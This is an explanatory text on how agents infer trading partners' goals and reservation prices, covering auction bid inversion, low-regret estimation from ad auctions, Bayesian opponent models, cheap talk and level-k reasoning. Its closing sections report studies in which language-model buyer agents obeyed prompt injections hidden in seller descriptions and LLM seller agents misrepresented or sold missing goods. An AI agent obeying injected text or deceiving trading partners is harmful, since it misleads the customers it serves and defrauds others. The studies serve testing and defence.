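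Suppose one of the sellers now asks $150, and an observer who considers hurry and profit equally likely motives wants to infer which one she has. A hurried seller would ask $150 in 95% of cases, while a profit-minded one follows the softmax rule with β = 0.2 per dollar. If the profit-minded seller expected her rival to ask $170, she would ask $150 only 27% of the time, and the probability of hurry rises to 0.78. If she expected her rival to ask $150, she would ask $150 herself 73% of the time, and the probability of hurry is only 0.57. The observer's conclusion therefore depends on an expectation that the observer cannot see.

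The observer can fill this gap by assuming an equilibrium, in which every agent's expectations about the others are correct and each responds to them as well as it can. In the quantal response equilibrium of the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (1995), each agent follows the softmax rule given the actual probabilities of the others' actions. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon, 2019) uses a related idea to extend the maximum-entropy method to several agents. But a game can have more than one equilibrium. If both sellers reliably choose the more profitable price, then both charging $170 is stable, and so is both charging $150. The observer still has to decide which equilibrium the sellers were in.

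The alternative is to assume that agents learn. After months of trading, a seller's agent has probably learned to do about as well as it would have done with the best single price, even if it never predicted its rivals correctly. An observer can then keep the goals under which the agent's record looks like successful learning and discard the others. Economists use a version of this method to estimate from bids how much bidders value an item. The method needs a long record, which a one-time sale, such as that of a used bicycle, doesn't provide.

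An agent's goals can refer to other agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to cases where one agent wants another to succeed or fail. For example, a bidder who pushes up the price of a bicycle he doesn't want may be trying to drain a competitor's budget. An observer who considers only goals about the bicycle will conclude that he values it highly.

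Inferring goals is harder when an agent faces many others at once. In one game that Cross and colleagues used, their agent faced seven others and kept a separate set of hypotheses for each. It did better than every other method in six of eight scenarios. In one episode, though, it lost heavily to players from a minority, whose strategy beats the natural response to what the majority plays. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent also met partners that cheated at first. It cheated back, they switched to cooperating as long as it did the same, and it then cooperated too. Their later cooperation was partly a response to how the agent had treated them, so an observer would need the record of both sides to judge their goals from it.

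## Estimating what a trader will pay or accept

In most sales, the most useful thing to infer about the other side is its reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Traders seldom reveal it, because a buyer who names the most he will pay usually ends up paying it. But his bids and refusals depend on his reservation price, and an observer who knows how they depend on it can use them to estimate it. This relationship differs between a sealed-bid auction, a market where software changes its bids all day, and a haggle over one bicycle.

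### Sealed bids

Suppose the bicycle's seller sells her child seat in a first-price sealed-bid auction. Each buyer submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder gets the seat and pays what he bid. A buyer who values the seat at $60 gains nothing by bidding $60, since he would pay what the seat is worth to him if he won. If he bids less, he profits when he wins but wins less often.

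Let *v* be his value for the seat, *b* his bid, and *n* the number of bidders including him. Let *G(b)* be the share of all bids that fall below *b*, and *g(b)* the density of bids at *b*, which is roughly the share of bids in a one-dollar range around it. If the others bid independently, he beats all *n* − 1 of them with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹, so his expected profit is

(v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹

Raising the bid by a cent costs him a cent in every auction he would have won anyway. It also lets him overtake a rival now and then, and each time that happens he gains *v* − *b*. At the best bid the two effects cancel:

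G(b)ⁿ⁻¹ = (v − b) × (n − 1) × g(b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻²

Solving for the value gives

v = b + G(b) ÷ ((n − 1) × g(b))

The last term is how much he shaded his bid. An observer can obtain everything on the right-hand side from past auctions. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) showed in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions* that the bids and the number of actual bidders are enough to recover the whole distribution of values without assuming its shape.

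Suppose bids for such seats are spread evenly from $0 to $50, with two bidders in each auction. At a bid of $30, *G* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.02, so the bidder's value is 30 + 0.6 ÷ 0.02, or $60. An analyst who wrongly assumes five bidders divides the $30 of shading by four and estimates the value at $37.50. The estimate is lower because a buyer facing four rivals has to bid closer to his value.

If the bidders are in equilibrium, an observer can learn from past bids what each expected of the others, whereas the observer of the two bicycle sellers had to guess. The formula rests on the assumptions that bidders care only about expected profit and that their values are private, independent of one another and drawn from the same distribution. Under these assumptions there is only one equilibrium, as Hsu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete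 Information*.

The analyst has to estimate *G* and *g* before applying the formula. The textbook chapter *Structural Models of Auctions* describes the usual method: the analyst calculates the share of bids below each amount to get *G*, smooths the bids into a curve to get *g*, applies the formula to every bid, and treats the results as a sample of values. The density *g* is the weak point because the formula divides by it. If few buyers happened to bid near $30 and the analyst put *g* at 0.01 instead of 0.02, the inferred value for a $30 bid would be $90.

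The same reasoning works for sellers. When sellers submit sealed quotes and the lowest wins, the version that Hsu and colleagues give for a seller's cost *c* is

c = b − (1 − G(b)) ÷ ((n − 1) × g(b))

If two bicycle sellers compete for each buyer and their quotes are spread evenly between $150 and $200, a quote of $170 implies that the seller would accept as little as $140.

Laboratory auctions let researchers check such estimates, because the experimenters assign each bidder a value. In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable*, Bajari and Hortacsu used bids from such experiments to compare four models, which treated bidders as risk-neutral, risk-averse, still learning, or prone to softmax-style errors. The risk-neutral equilibrium model produced what they call quite reasonable estimates after a slight change to allow for differences between bidders. But bidders in these experiments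 often bid more than that model predicts, and the values estimated from their bids are then too high. If nobody bids more than the item is worth to them, a cautious analyst can treat the model's estimate as a ceiling on the bidder's value and the bid as a floor.

Language models may be further from equilibrium than people are. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested them in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post prices and a deal closes when a bid meets an asking price. With the 11 buyers and 11 sellers in this market, theory predicts six trades a round at $2.00. In a 1962 experiment with human traders, the typical deviation from the equilibrium price had fallen to 3.5% by the fifth round. The models' fifth-round deviation was 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-5.4 agents made only 2.2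 to 3.8 trades a round on average, because they kept improving their offers by a cent without closing the gap between bids and asking prices. An observer who treated those offers as equilibrium bids would have learned more about how the model bargains than about what any trader would pay or accept. These results suggest caution in applying the formula to language models, but they don't test it directly, because a double auction has different rules from a first-price auction.

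### Bids by learning algorithms

Search engines auction advertising space whenever somebody searches, so an advertiser's software may enter thousands of auctions a day and adjust its bid as results come in. At any given time, that bid may be a poor response to competitors' bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, therefore assumed only that bidders have low regret, not that they are in equilibrium. A bidder's regret is the difference between what it earned on average and what it would have earned by always making the single bid that was best in hindsight. Many standard learning algorithms guarantee that this difference shrinks over time. Bidders in a stable equilibrium have no regret, but bidders who are still adjusting their bids can also have low regret.

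Low regret limits the bidder's value from both sides. Suppose a bicycle shop's software changes its bid every hour and ends the week with 100 clicks for $100. The auction records show that a higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140. Those 20 extra clicks would have cost $2 each, so if the shop has no regret, a click is worth at most $2 to it. A lower fixed bid would have brought 80 clicks for $76. That would have saved $24 on 20 clicks, so a click is worth at least $1.20. In general, for every alternative bid *b′*,

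v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε

where *v* is the value of a click, *ΔP* and *ΔC* are the changes in clicks and in cost from using *b′* throughout, and *ε* is the amount of regret the observer allows. If the observer allows the shop $4 of regret for the week, the range widens to between $1.00 and $2.20. Each further alternative bid can only narrow it. The method therefore returns a set of values for each level of regret. When no value fits, the observer has to allow more regret until one does.

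This weaker assumption requires little extra data. Under mild conditions, the error in the estimated set shrinks with about the cube root of the number of auctions sampled, so eight times the data halves the error. Nekipelov and colleagues compare this with an equilibrium method whose error shrinks at the same rate, apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's search engine Bing, all in one industry, over one week. They picked accounts whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, because software had probably set those bids. For each listing, which pairs an advert with a search term, they inferred the advertiser's value by choosing the one that required the least regret as a share of the best achievable profit. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values. In a typical account, almost 30%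 of listings required practically no regret, and regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly up to about 40%. The researchers interpret high regret as a sign that the bidder was still learning. They also suggest that half the listings had reached a stable state, which doesn't match their own figure of 30%.

The Bing data could not show whether the estimates were right, because only the advertisers knew what a click was worth to them. Nisan and Noti (2016) could check such estimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* because they had assigned the values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people played advertisers in groups of five for 25 minutes, with a new auction every second. The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as the game went on.

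Half of the bidders played under the payment rule that search engines commonly use, in which bidders pay just enough to keep their position. For this half, the low-regret estimates had a typical error of 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two equilibrium methods. Only the difference from the method with the 30.6% error was statistically significant. The other half played under a rule that makes it best to bid one's true value. For them, using a person's average bid as the estimate of their value was as accurate as the low-regret method, with an error of 23.4% for each.

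Every method was least accurate for the players whose clicks were worth least. These players kept bidding for prominent positions that weren't worth the price to them, and under the search engines' rule the low-regret method estimated the lowest values at 137% of their true level on average. Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so these players overbid because they had been given low values, not because of the kind of people they were. A seller who takes persistent bidding as proof of a high value will overestimate what the item is worth to the buyers who value it least.

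The estimates improved when Nisan and Noti averaged all the candidate values, giving more weight to those that implied less regret. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020), Noti and Syrgkanis applied a softmax version of this average to two weeks of Bing data from thousands of bidders, and it gave steadier results than choosing the single value with the least regret. They tested the approach by predicting later bids. Models of low-regret learners predicted better than a model in which advertisers respond perfectly to the latest conditions. The low-regret models were about as good as machine-learning forecasts in a stable market, and significantly better when the market changed. Predictions improved further when the model allowed for advertisers valuing being seen as well as clicks, which suggests that clicks are only part of what they want.

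Low-regret inference requires calculating what alternative bids would have earned. Noti and Syrgkanis had these figures from a Microsoft system, but a rival advertiser would not have them. The method is therefore mainly useful to the company that runs the market and anyone it shares its records with.

### Refusals and counter-offers

An agent buying a single bicycle for someone sees only a few refusals and counter-offers from the seller. After each one, it has to revise its estimate of the lowest price the seller will accept. In research on automated negotiation, the agent usually does this with an opponent model that it updates by Bayes' rule.

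Suppose the buyer's agent is now bargaining for a better bicycle. It thinks the seller's floor is equally likely to be $300, $350 or $400. It offers $360 and she refuses. If her floor were $400, she would be certain to refuse. If it were $350, she might accept, but $360 would leave her only $10 ahead and she might hope for more, so the agent puts the chance of refusal at 0.6. If her floor were $300, the agent puts the chance at 0.3.

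| Seller's floor | Probability before the refusal | Chance that she refuses $360 | Probability after the refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| $350 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| $400 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.53 |

After the refusal, $400 is the most likely floor, but the probability that the seller would gain by selling at $360 is still nearly one half. If she then asks for $390, her floor cannot be $400. If this counter-offer is equally likely under the other two floors, their probabilities become 0.33 for $300 and 0.67 for $350.

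The result is only as accurate as the assumed chances of refusal. If the seller's agent turns down every first offer on principle, all three chances are 1 and the refusal provides no information.

Most deals have several terms, and the other side may care about some much more than others. Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov (2008) developed a Bayesian framework for such negotiations that researchers still build on. Each hypothesis about the opponent's preferences gives every issue, such as the price or the collection date, a weight for its importance and every option a score. A deal's value to the opponent is the sum of the chosen options' scores, each multiplied by the weight of its issue. The model also assumes that the opponent starts by asking for nearly everything it wants and settles for a little less each round. An offer is therefore most probable under the hypotheses in which its value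 is close to what the opponent should be aiming for in that round.

Suppose the seller first asks for $200 with collection on Saturday, then comes down to $170 but still insists on Saturday. The buyer's agent considers two equally likely hypotheses, that she cares more about price or that she cares more about the date. Let $200 score 1, $170 score 0.5, and Saturday score 1. If price has a weight of 0.7 and the date 0.3, the second offer is worth 0.65 to her. With the weights reversed, it is worth 0.85. The agent expects her to be aiming for about 0.85 by now, and it compares the two values using a normal curve centred there with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that the date matters more to her is now 0.88. If the agent had expected her to concede faster and aim for 0.65, the same offer would have given a probability of 0.12. A seller who cares little about price and one who concedes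 quickly can make identical offers, so the agent needs independent evidence of how fast this seller concedes.

### Adding what the other side says

Offers alone are weak evidence of what a trader will pay or accept. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, April 2026) cites a 2016 survey of opponent models by Tim Baarslag and colleagues for the point that methods based only on numbers give unstable estimates when uncertainty is high. The paper's own method also uses the messages that accompany the offers.

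A language model first converts the messages into signals, each with a target (an issue, an option, or a comparison between two of either) and a stance ("prefer" or "oppose"). The agent then calculates the signal's probability under each hypothesis about the speaker. For a stated preference for one issue, this is the issue's weight divided by the sum of all the weights, a rule known as Luce's choice axiom. If the bicycle's seller writes that she really needs it gone by Saturday, the signal's probability is 0.7 under the hypothesis that the date matters more and 0.3 under the other. The agent multiplies its estimate from the offers by these probabilities and rescales the result, which raises the probability that the date matters more from 0.88 to 0.95.

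That multiplication is correct only if the message and the offer are independent given the negotiator's preferences. Negotiators often use messages to justify their offers, so the agent may count the same fact twice. Konishi and colleagues increased this risk by instructing the language model to take account of the flow of proposed deals, include preferences that a party hadn't mentioned, and return at least one signal for every party.

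The test was a simulated negotiation over a sports park, in an environment that Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues built in 2024. The developer, the federal tourism department, an environmental league, a labour union, neighbouring cities and the mayor had to settle five issues: infrastructure, ecological damage, employment rules, federal funding and compensation for the neighbouring cities. Each of the six parties had private scores for every option and a private threshold that a deal had to exceed. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 satisfied at least five parties including the developer and the tourism department, which both held vetoes. Only three satisfied all six. In each of the 24 rounds, one party proposed a deal and explained it.

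The agents considered all 120 possible rankings of the five issues by importance, and 720 combinations of simple preference shapes for the options. Konishi and colleagues compared their method with three others. The first used only the offers, as Hindriks and Tykhonov did. The second had the language model guess each party's scores directly, and the third made no explicit estimate. All four methods used GPT-4.1. In one version only the developer, which led the talks, estimated the others' preferences, and in another every party did. Each version ran 500 times.

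| Evidence and method | Who estimated | Share of runs in which all six agreed | Share in which at least five agreed, including both veto holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explicit estimate | Nobody | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Offers only, by Bayes' rule | Developer | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Offers only, by Bayes' rule | Everyone | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Offers and messages, by Bayes' rule | Developer | 0.46 | 0.78 |
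| Offers and messages, by Bayes' rule | Everyone | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Direct guess by the language model | Developer | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Direct guess by the language model | Everyone | 0.32 | 0.69 |

With 500 runs, chance moves each of these shares by about 0.02. The rise from 0.56 to 0.62 in full agreements is probably real, though the evidence is not strong. The difference between 0.45 and 0.46 is too small to distinguish from chance. On the looser measure, the method that ignored the messages did slightly better in both versions. Most of the improvement over making no estimate came from Bayesian updating on the offers, and the messages added a little.

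The accuracy figures are similar. The mean squared error of the developer's estimates was 159 with the messages, 189 with offers alone and 163 for the direct guesses. The square roots give typical errors of about 12.6, 13.7 and 12.8 points, on a party's scores that could reach 60 for one option. The messages reduced the error most for the environmental league, from 324 to 201, but increased it for the mayor, from 112 to 159. GPT-4.1 was no longer new when the paper appeared, and a stronger model might be better at both guessing scores and extracting signals.

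Konishi and colleagues list several limits. They tested only one scenario, and the number of hypotheses grows factorially with the number of issues, although approximations exist. The method assumes that the parties' messages are broadly truthful, and it doesn't estimate the thresholds at which parties walk away. This last limit is serious for a buyer's agent, which could know that the seller cares most about Saturday without knowing whether she would take $150. The agent would have to estimate her floor, as in the $360 example, as well as her priorities.

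### Choosing a method and noticing when it fails

The choice of method depends mostly on the observer's records. With sealed bids from many similar sales and a reliable count of the bidders, the auction formula gives the most precise answer. When the same software bids repeatedly and the observer can calculate what other bids would have earned, the low-regret method needs weaker assumptions. An agent in a single haggle has little choice but to use an opponent model, though it can borrow from the other methods. For example, if it has sealed quotes from sellers of similar bicycles, it can use the auction formula to estimate a distribution of floors and start from that instead of three equal guesses, which are less informative.

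In a sealed-bid auction, an inferred value that falls as the bid rises suggests that the inference is wrong. A buyer who values an item more gains more from any extra chance of winning it, so in equilibrium he never bids less than a buyer who values it less. Suppose that, with two bidders per auction, half of all bids are below $20 and the density of bids at $20 is 0.01. A bid of $20 then implies a value of $70. If 70% of bids are below $30 and the density at $30 is 0.035, a bid of $30 implies a value of only $50. Hsu and colleagues developed a statistical test for this kind of reversal and applied it to bids for asphalt paving contracts that earlier researchers had examined for collusion. They found evidence of reversals only in the data where the earlier researchers had detected collusion.

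A reversal shows that some assumption is wrong but doesn't identify which one. Bidders may be colluding, making mistakes or acting on false beliefs about their rivals, or their values may not be independent. An analyst learns even less when the inferred values pass the test. The analyst who assumed five bidders instead of two would infer a value of 1.25 times the bid in every case. Those values rise with the bid, so they would pass even though the assumption is wrong.

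When a bidder uses a learning algorithm, an analyst can check whether any value makes the regret small. If regret starts high and then falls, the software was probably still learning, and the analyst can discard the early records, as Nisan and Noti did with the first half of each game. If regret stays high, the bidder's value may have changed, or the bidder may want something the model leaves out, such as visibility. Low regret doesn't guarantee a correct estimate, because someone who steadily overbids looks the same as someone with a higher value.

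In a haggle, the agent should distrust its model when the other side does something that every hypothesis made improbable. If the agent thought the seller's floor was $300, $350 or $400 and she accepts $290, all three hypotheses were wrong, perhaps because she has a deadline the agent didn't know about. A subtler sign is a conflict between her words and her offers, such as saying Saturday matters most and then giving it up before she lowers the price. Konishi and colleagues propose that a future version should give messages less weight when they don't fit the speaker's offers. An agent bargaining against a stranger already needs something similar, since a seller who knows the buyer's agent is listening has a reason to exaggerate.

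## Inference when the other side knows it is being watched

Once the other side knows that an agent is drawing conclusions from its offers, refusals and messages, the agent can no longer safely treat them as by-products of what the other side wants. A buyer who expects to pay more after showing interest can hide that interest, and a seller can overstate the condition of a worn bicycle. The agent then has to work out what each kind of buyer or seller would do, given that they expect the agent to draw conclusions from it.

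### Refusing now to pay less later

Suppose a bicycle shop hopes to sell the same customer a service this year and another next year. Each service is worth $100 to him with probability 0.7 and $60 with probability 0.3, and his value is the same in both years. The shop knows these odds but not his value. Both sides treat a dollar next year as worth 90 cents today. The shop sets a price each year and cannot commit to next year's price in advance.

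Only a high-value customer would pay more than $60, so if he does, the shop knows to charge him $100 next year. If he refuses and the shop concludes that his value is low, next year's price will be $60. That would leave him $40 better off next year, which is worth $36 today. He therefore waits unless the first price is at most $64. At $64, the shop's expected revenue is

0.7 × 64 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60) = $124

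If the shop could commit to charging $100 in both years and ignore what it learns, the customer would gain nothing by waiting. The shop would then expect 70 + 0.9 × 70, or $133, so being able to learn costs it $9. Learning would help the shop if the customer never thought about next year. It could charge him $100 first, drop the price to $60 after a refusal, and expect $149.

Other first prices don't solve the problem. If the shop charges everyone $60 this year, it learns nothing and expects $123. If it asks for more than $64, high-value customers can't all refuse in equilibrium, because the shop would learn nothing from a refusal and would charge $100 next year anyway. Some of them buy and others wait, and the shop expects at most $88.

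The ratchet effect is best known from regulation, where a firm that performs well may face a stricter target next time and so has a reason to hold back. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies the effect in online advertising, where a seller may quote prices to the same buyer thousands of times a day. A buyer who accepts only prices near zero will teach an ordinary learning algorithm to charge prices near zero. By the usual measure, the algorithm has almost no regret, since no fixed price would have earned more from a buyer who behaved like that. Amin and colleagues therefore compared the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, and called the shortfall strategic regret.

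For a buyer whose value never changes, they proposed starting at the highest possible price, lowering it slightly after each refusal and never raising it, so that each refusal gains the buyer only a small reduction. How well this works depends on how impatient she is. Suppose she values each round's gain 10% less than the previous round's, and the item is worth half the starting price to her. By their formula, the seller then loses at most about 41% of the revenue a truthful buyer would bring over 10,000 rounds, and at most about 4% over a million. They also proved that if the buyer is perfectly patient, any algorithm's worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

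Many real buyers don't plan ahead like this. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) analyses a mixture of buyers who plan and naive buyers, who accept any price below their value. With two rounds and evenly spread values, the seller does best to start high and lower the price as long as fewer than about 63% of buyers plan ahead. Above that share, the seller does best to start low and raise the price. Adding a few naive buyers to a population of planners can reduce revenue further, because a refusal becomes a more convincing sign of a low value. Over an endless series of sales, naive buyers help the seller instead. Earlier work had predicted that patient planners could get the item for free, but that equilibrium disappears once some buyers are naive. In a natural family of the remaining equilibria, the seller earns a substantial fraction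 of what it could earn by committing to prices in advance. Shopping agents may make planning ahead more common, since software can easily compare future prices.

Buyers can also disguise the data a seller uses to set their prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model by Liu and colleagues in which buyers alter the characteristics they report to look less willing to pay. More data doesn't remove the resulting error in the seller's estimates, because the buyers are responding to the pricing rule. A seller who knows how much such changes cost the buyers can correct for them.

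The same incentive can appear within a single auction. *From PBS to ePBS* (2026) models firms bidding to assemble the next block of transactions on a blockchain. The auctioneer can accept an early bid or show it to a rival and hold another round. A very high first bid may end the auction, but a moderate one mostly gives the rival an amount to beat. Bidders in the model therefore lower their first bids, and many bid the same amount even though they value winning differently.

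### When to believe what the other side says

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be verified. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that such messages can still carry information if the two sides' interests overlap enough.

Suppose the condition of a used bicycle is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and only the seller's agent knows where. The buyer's agent wants an accurate estimate. The seller wants the estimate to be 0.12 too high, which would improve the price without making the buyer demand his money back. If the buyer's agent believed exact figures, the seller would have her agent add 0.12. The buyer's agent would learn to subtract 0.12, the seller's agent would add more, and the figures would stop being reliable.

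A vaguer claim can still be credible. If "poor" means below 0.26 and "good" means anything higher, the buyer's agent assumes the middle of each range, 0.13 for "poor" and 0.63 for "good". A seller whose bicycle is at 0.20 would like an estimate of 0.32. Saying "poor" makes the estimate 0.19 too low for her, while saying "good" makes it 0.31 too high, so she tells the truth. The boundary is at 0.26 because a seller there would like an estimate of 0.38, exactly halfway between the two estimates.

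If *b* is the sender's bias, here 0.12, each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. When the scale is uniform and losses grow with the square of the error, the largest possible number of ranges is

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up

With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one range is left, so messages convey nothing. Economists call this babbling, and it is a possible equilibrium even when the bias is small. Crawford and Sobel proved under much more general assumptions that equilibrium messages are ranges. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

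When only the price is being negotiated, every seller wants the buyer to think that the lowest price she will accept is high, so the buyer's agent learns nothing when she simply states one. "I can only do Saturday" is more credible, because a seller who was free all week would risk losing buyers by saying it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Those models fit evidence that the buyer can check, such as a mechanic's report. If a seller could easily share a report and doesn't, the buyer's agent should suspect that it is bad.

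Language models reveal more than this theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the role of a biased sender, told them the true state and their payoff, and measured how much information their messages conveyed. In the table, 1 means full revelation and 0 means none. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which gave too many malformed answers.

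| Sender's bias | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the prompt included the number of ranges in the equilibrium, the models built for step-by-step reasoning stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages. These models could be strategically vague, but usually weren't until prompted. A buyer's agent shouldn't rely on this openness, because a seller can prompt her own agent to be vague. It also wouldn't know how much to subtract in a real sale.

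### Prices that allow for better-informed traders

An agent that trades with strangers can protect itself without finding out which of them are better informed. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed how a market maker does this. A market maker is a dealer that stands ready to buy at one price, the bid, and sell at a higher one, the ask.

Suppose a share will turn out to be worth $110 or $90, with equal probability. One trader in five knows which, and buys or sells accordingly. The others are equally likely to buy or sell, for unrelated reasons such as needing cash. If the share is worth $110, the chance that the next order is a buy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If it is worth $90, the chance is 0.4. A buy order therefore raises the probability of the higher value to 0.6 and the expected value to $102. The dealer asks $102 from the start,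 and by the same reasoning bids $98.

At these prices, the dealer loses $8 on each sale to an informed buyer and gains an average of $2 on each sale to an uninformed one. It breaks even because there are four uninformed buyers for every informed one. After one trader buys, the dealer raises its bid to $100 and its ask to about $103.85. As orders accumulate, the dealer's estimate tends to approach the informed traders' estimate.

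This protection fails if too many traders are informed. Suppose uninformed traders will accept a loss of at most $3. If 40% of traders were informed, the ask would have to be $104, and the uninformed buyers would stay away. That would leave only informed buyers, and the dealer would lose money at any ask below $110. Trade would stop, and so would the flow of information that would have narrowed the gap. Glosten and Milgrom note that such a market stays closed until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way.

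An agent with a standing offer to buy used bicycles faces the same problem. Some owners who accept will know that their bicycle has a cracked frame, so the agent should offer what a bicycle is worth given that its owner is willing to sell at that price.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In the bicycle shop example, the customer considers what the shop will conclude from a purchase, and the shop allows for this when it sets its first price. A shop that took refusals at face value would charge $100, see every customer refuse, and charge $60 the following year. It would earn $54 in today's money instead of $124.

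A standard way to plan under uncertainty is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and chooses actions by their expected results, including what each action would reveal. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011), Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended this to interactive POMDPs, where the agent is also uncertain about other agents' abilities, preferences, beliefs and intended actions. Those agents may have beliefs about the agent's own beliefs, so the modelling can continue to any depth.

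Each level of reasoning about the other side's beliefs adds a great many hypotheses. Suppose the buyer's agent considers three possible floors for the seller. If it also considers what probabilities she assigns to three possible limits for the buyer, rounded to the nearest tenth, she could hold any of 66 beliefs. Combined with the three floors, these make 198 hypotheses. If the agent then assumes that she assigns probabilities to 198 similar hypotheses about the buyer, the number rises to nearly 100 quadrillion.

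Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced this burden by tracking a random sample of beliefs at each level. The number of plans the agent has to compare also grows quickly, and sampling doesn't reduce it. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that in another approximate method, the belief's dimension grows exponentially with the number of steps the other agent plans ahead.

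Level-*k* reasoning is a simpler approach. A level-0 player follows a fixed habit, and a player at any higher level responds to someone one level below. Suppose a level-0 seller always asks for $20 more than her floor. A level-1 buyer subtracts $20 from the asking price. A level-2 seller with a floor of $140 asks for $200 so that a level-1 buyer will infer a floor of $180, and a level-3 buyer subtracts $60. If that level-3 buyer meets a level-0 seller who asks for $160, he will think her floor is $100 and may lose the sale by holding out for a price below her actual floor of $140. A player does best by reasoning one level above the other side, so deeper reasoning is not always safer.

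One level of inference is enough when the other side gains nothing by misleading the observer or doesn't respond to the observer, like the seller's software that cuts its price by $5 a day. A second level is worth the extra effort when the same parties will meet again, or when one side can profit from changing what the other believes.

### How far sellers' claims move language-model agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study agents that trade with each other. Customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay. To test the customers' agents, the researchers gave some businesses false descriptions, with invented credentials or popularity, or alarming claims about competitors. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, which are text disguised as instructions to the customer's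 agent.

The researchers measured how many payments the manipulative businesses received, out of a possible 3.0. Manipulation had almost no effect when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the customers' agent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged fewer than 1.0 such payments, though the stronger prompt injection raised Gemini's average to 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse. Under prompt injection, they often sent all their payments to the manipulative business, and false claims about credentials and popularity also worked well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the differences between them are more informative than the individual scores.

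Sellers could gain an advantage without lying, by making the first proposal. When several businesses made proposals, the agents chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time. The advantage was smallest with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every false claim but always took the first proposal in some conditions, so its choice reflected who answered first more than what its customer preferred.

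Longer lists of search results also led to worse purchases. With 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer. Their market used invented data. It also had no memory, so agents could not learn from experience and sellers had no reputation to lose.

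Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, added reputations. GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers in a market where only sellers knew the quality of their goods. Sellers exploited the weaknesses of a system based on ratings alone. Deception fell when, in a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit that they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. The deposit makes a claim informative because it costs a liar more than an honest seller.

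Suppose a seller can charge $60 for a child seat advertised as high quality. A good one costs her $35 and a bad one $20, so lying raises her profit from $25 to $40. If she must also post a $30 deposit, which she loses when a buyer successfully challenges a false claim, her profit from lying falls to $10 in those cases. Honesty is then more profitable if buyers successfully challenge more than half of false claims. If a buyer's agent never challenged claims, the deposit would not be evidence of quality.

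*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets, each with 100 agents that could both buy and sell. After 30 days, the researchers gave 20 agents in each market one of five models and ran it for another week. With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of these agents' agreed sales went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than stated. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and for GPT-5.4 it reached 55.5%. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods the sellers never had. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once, so smaller differences between models could be due to chance.

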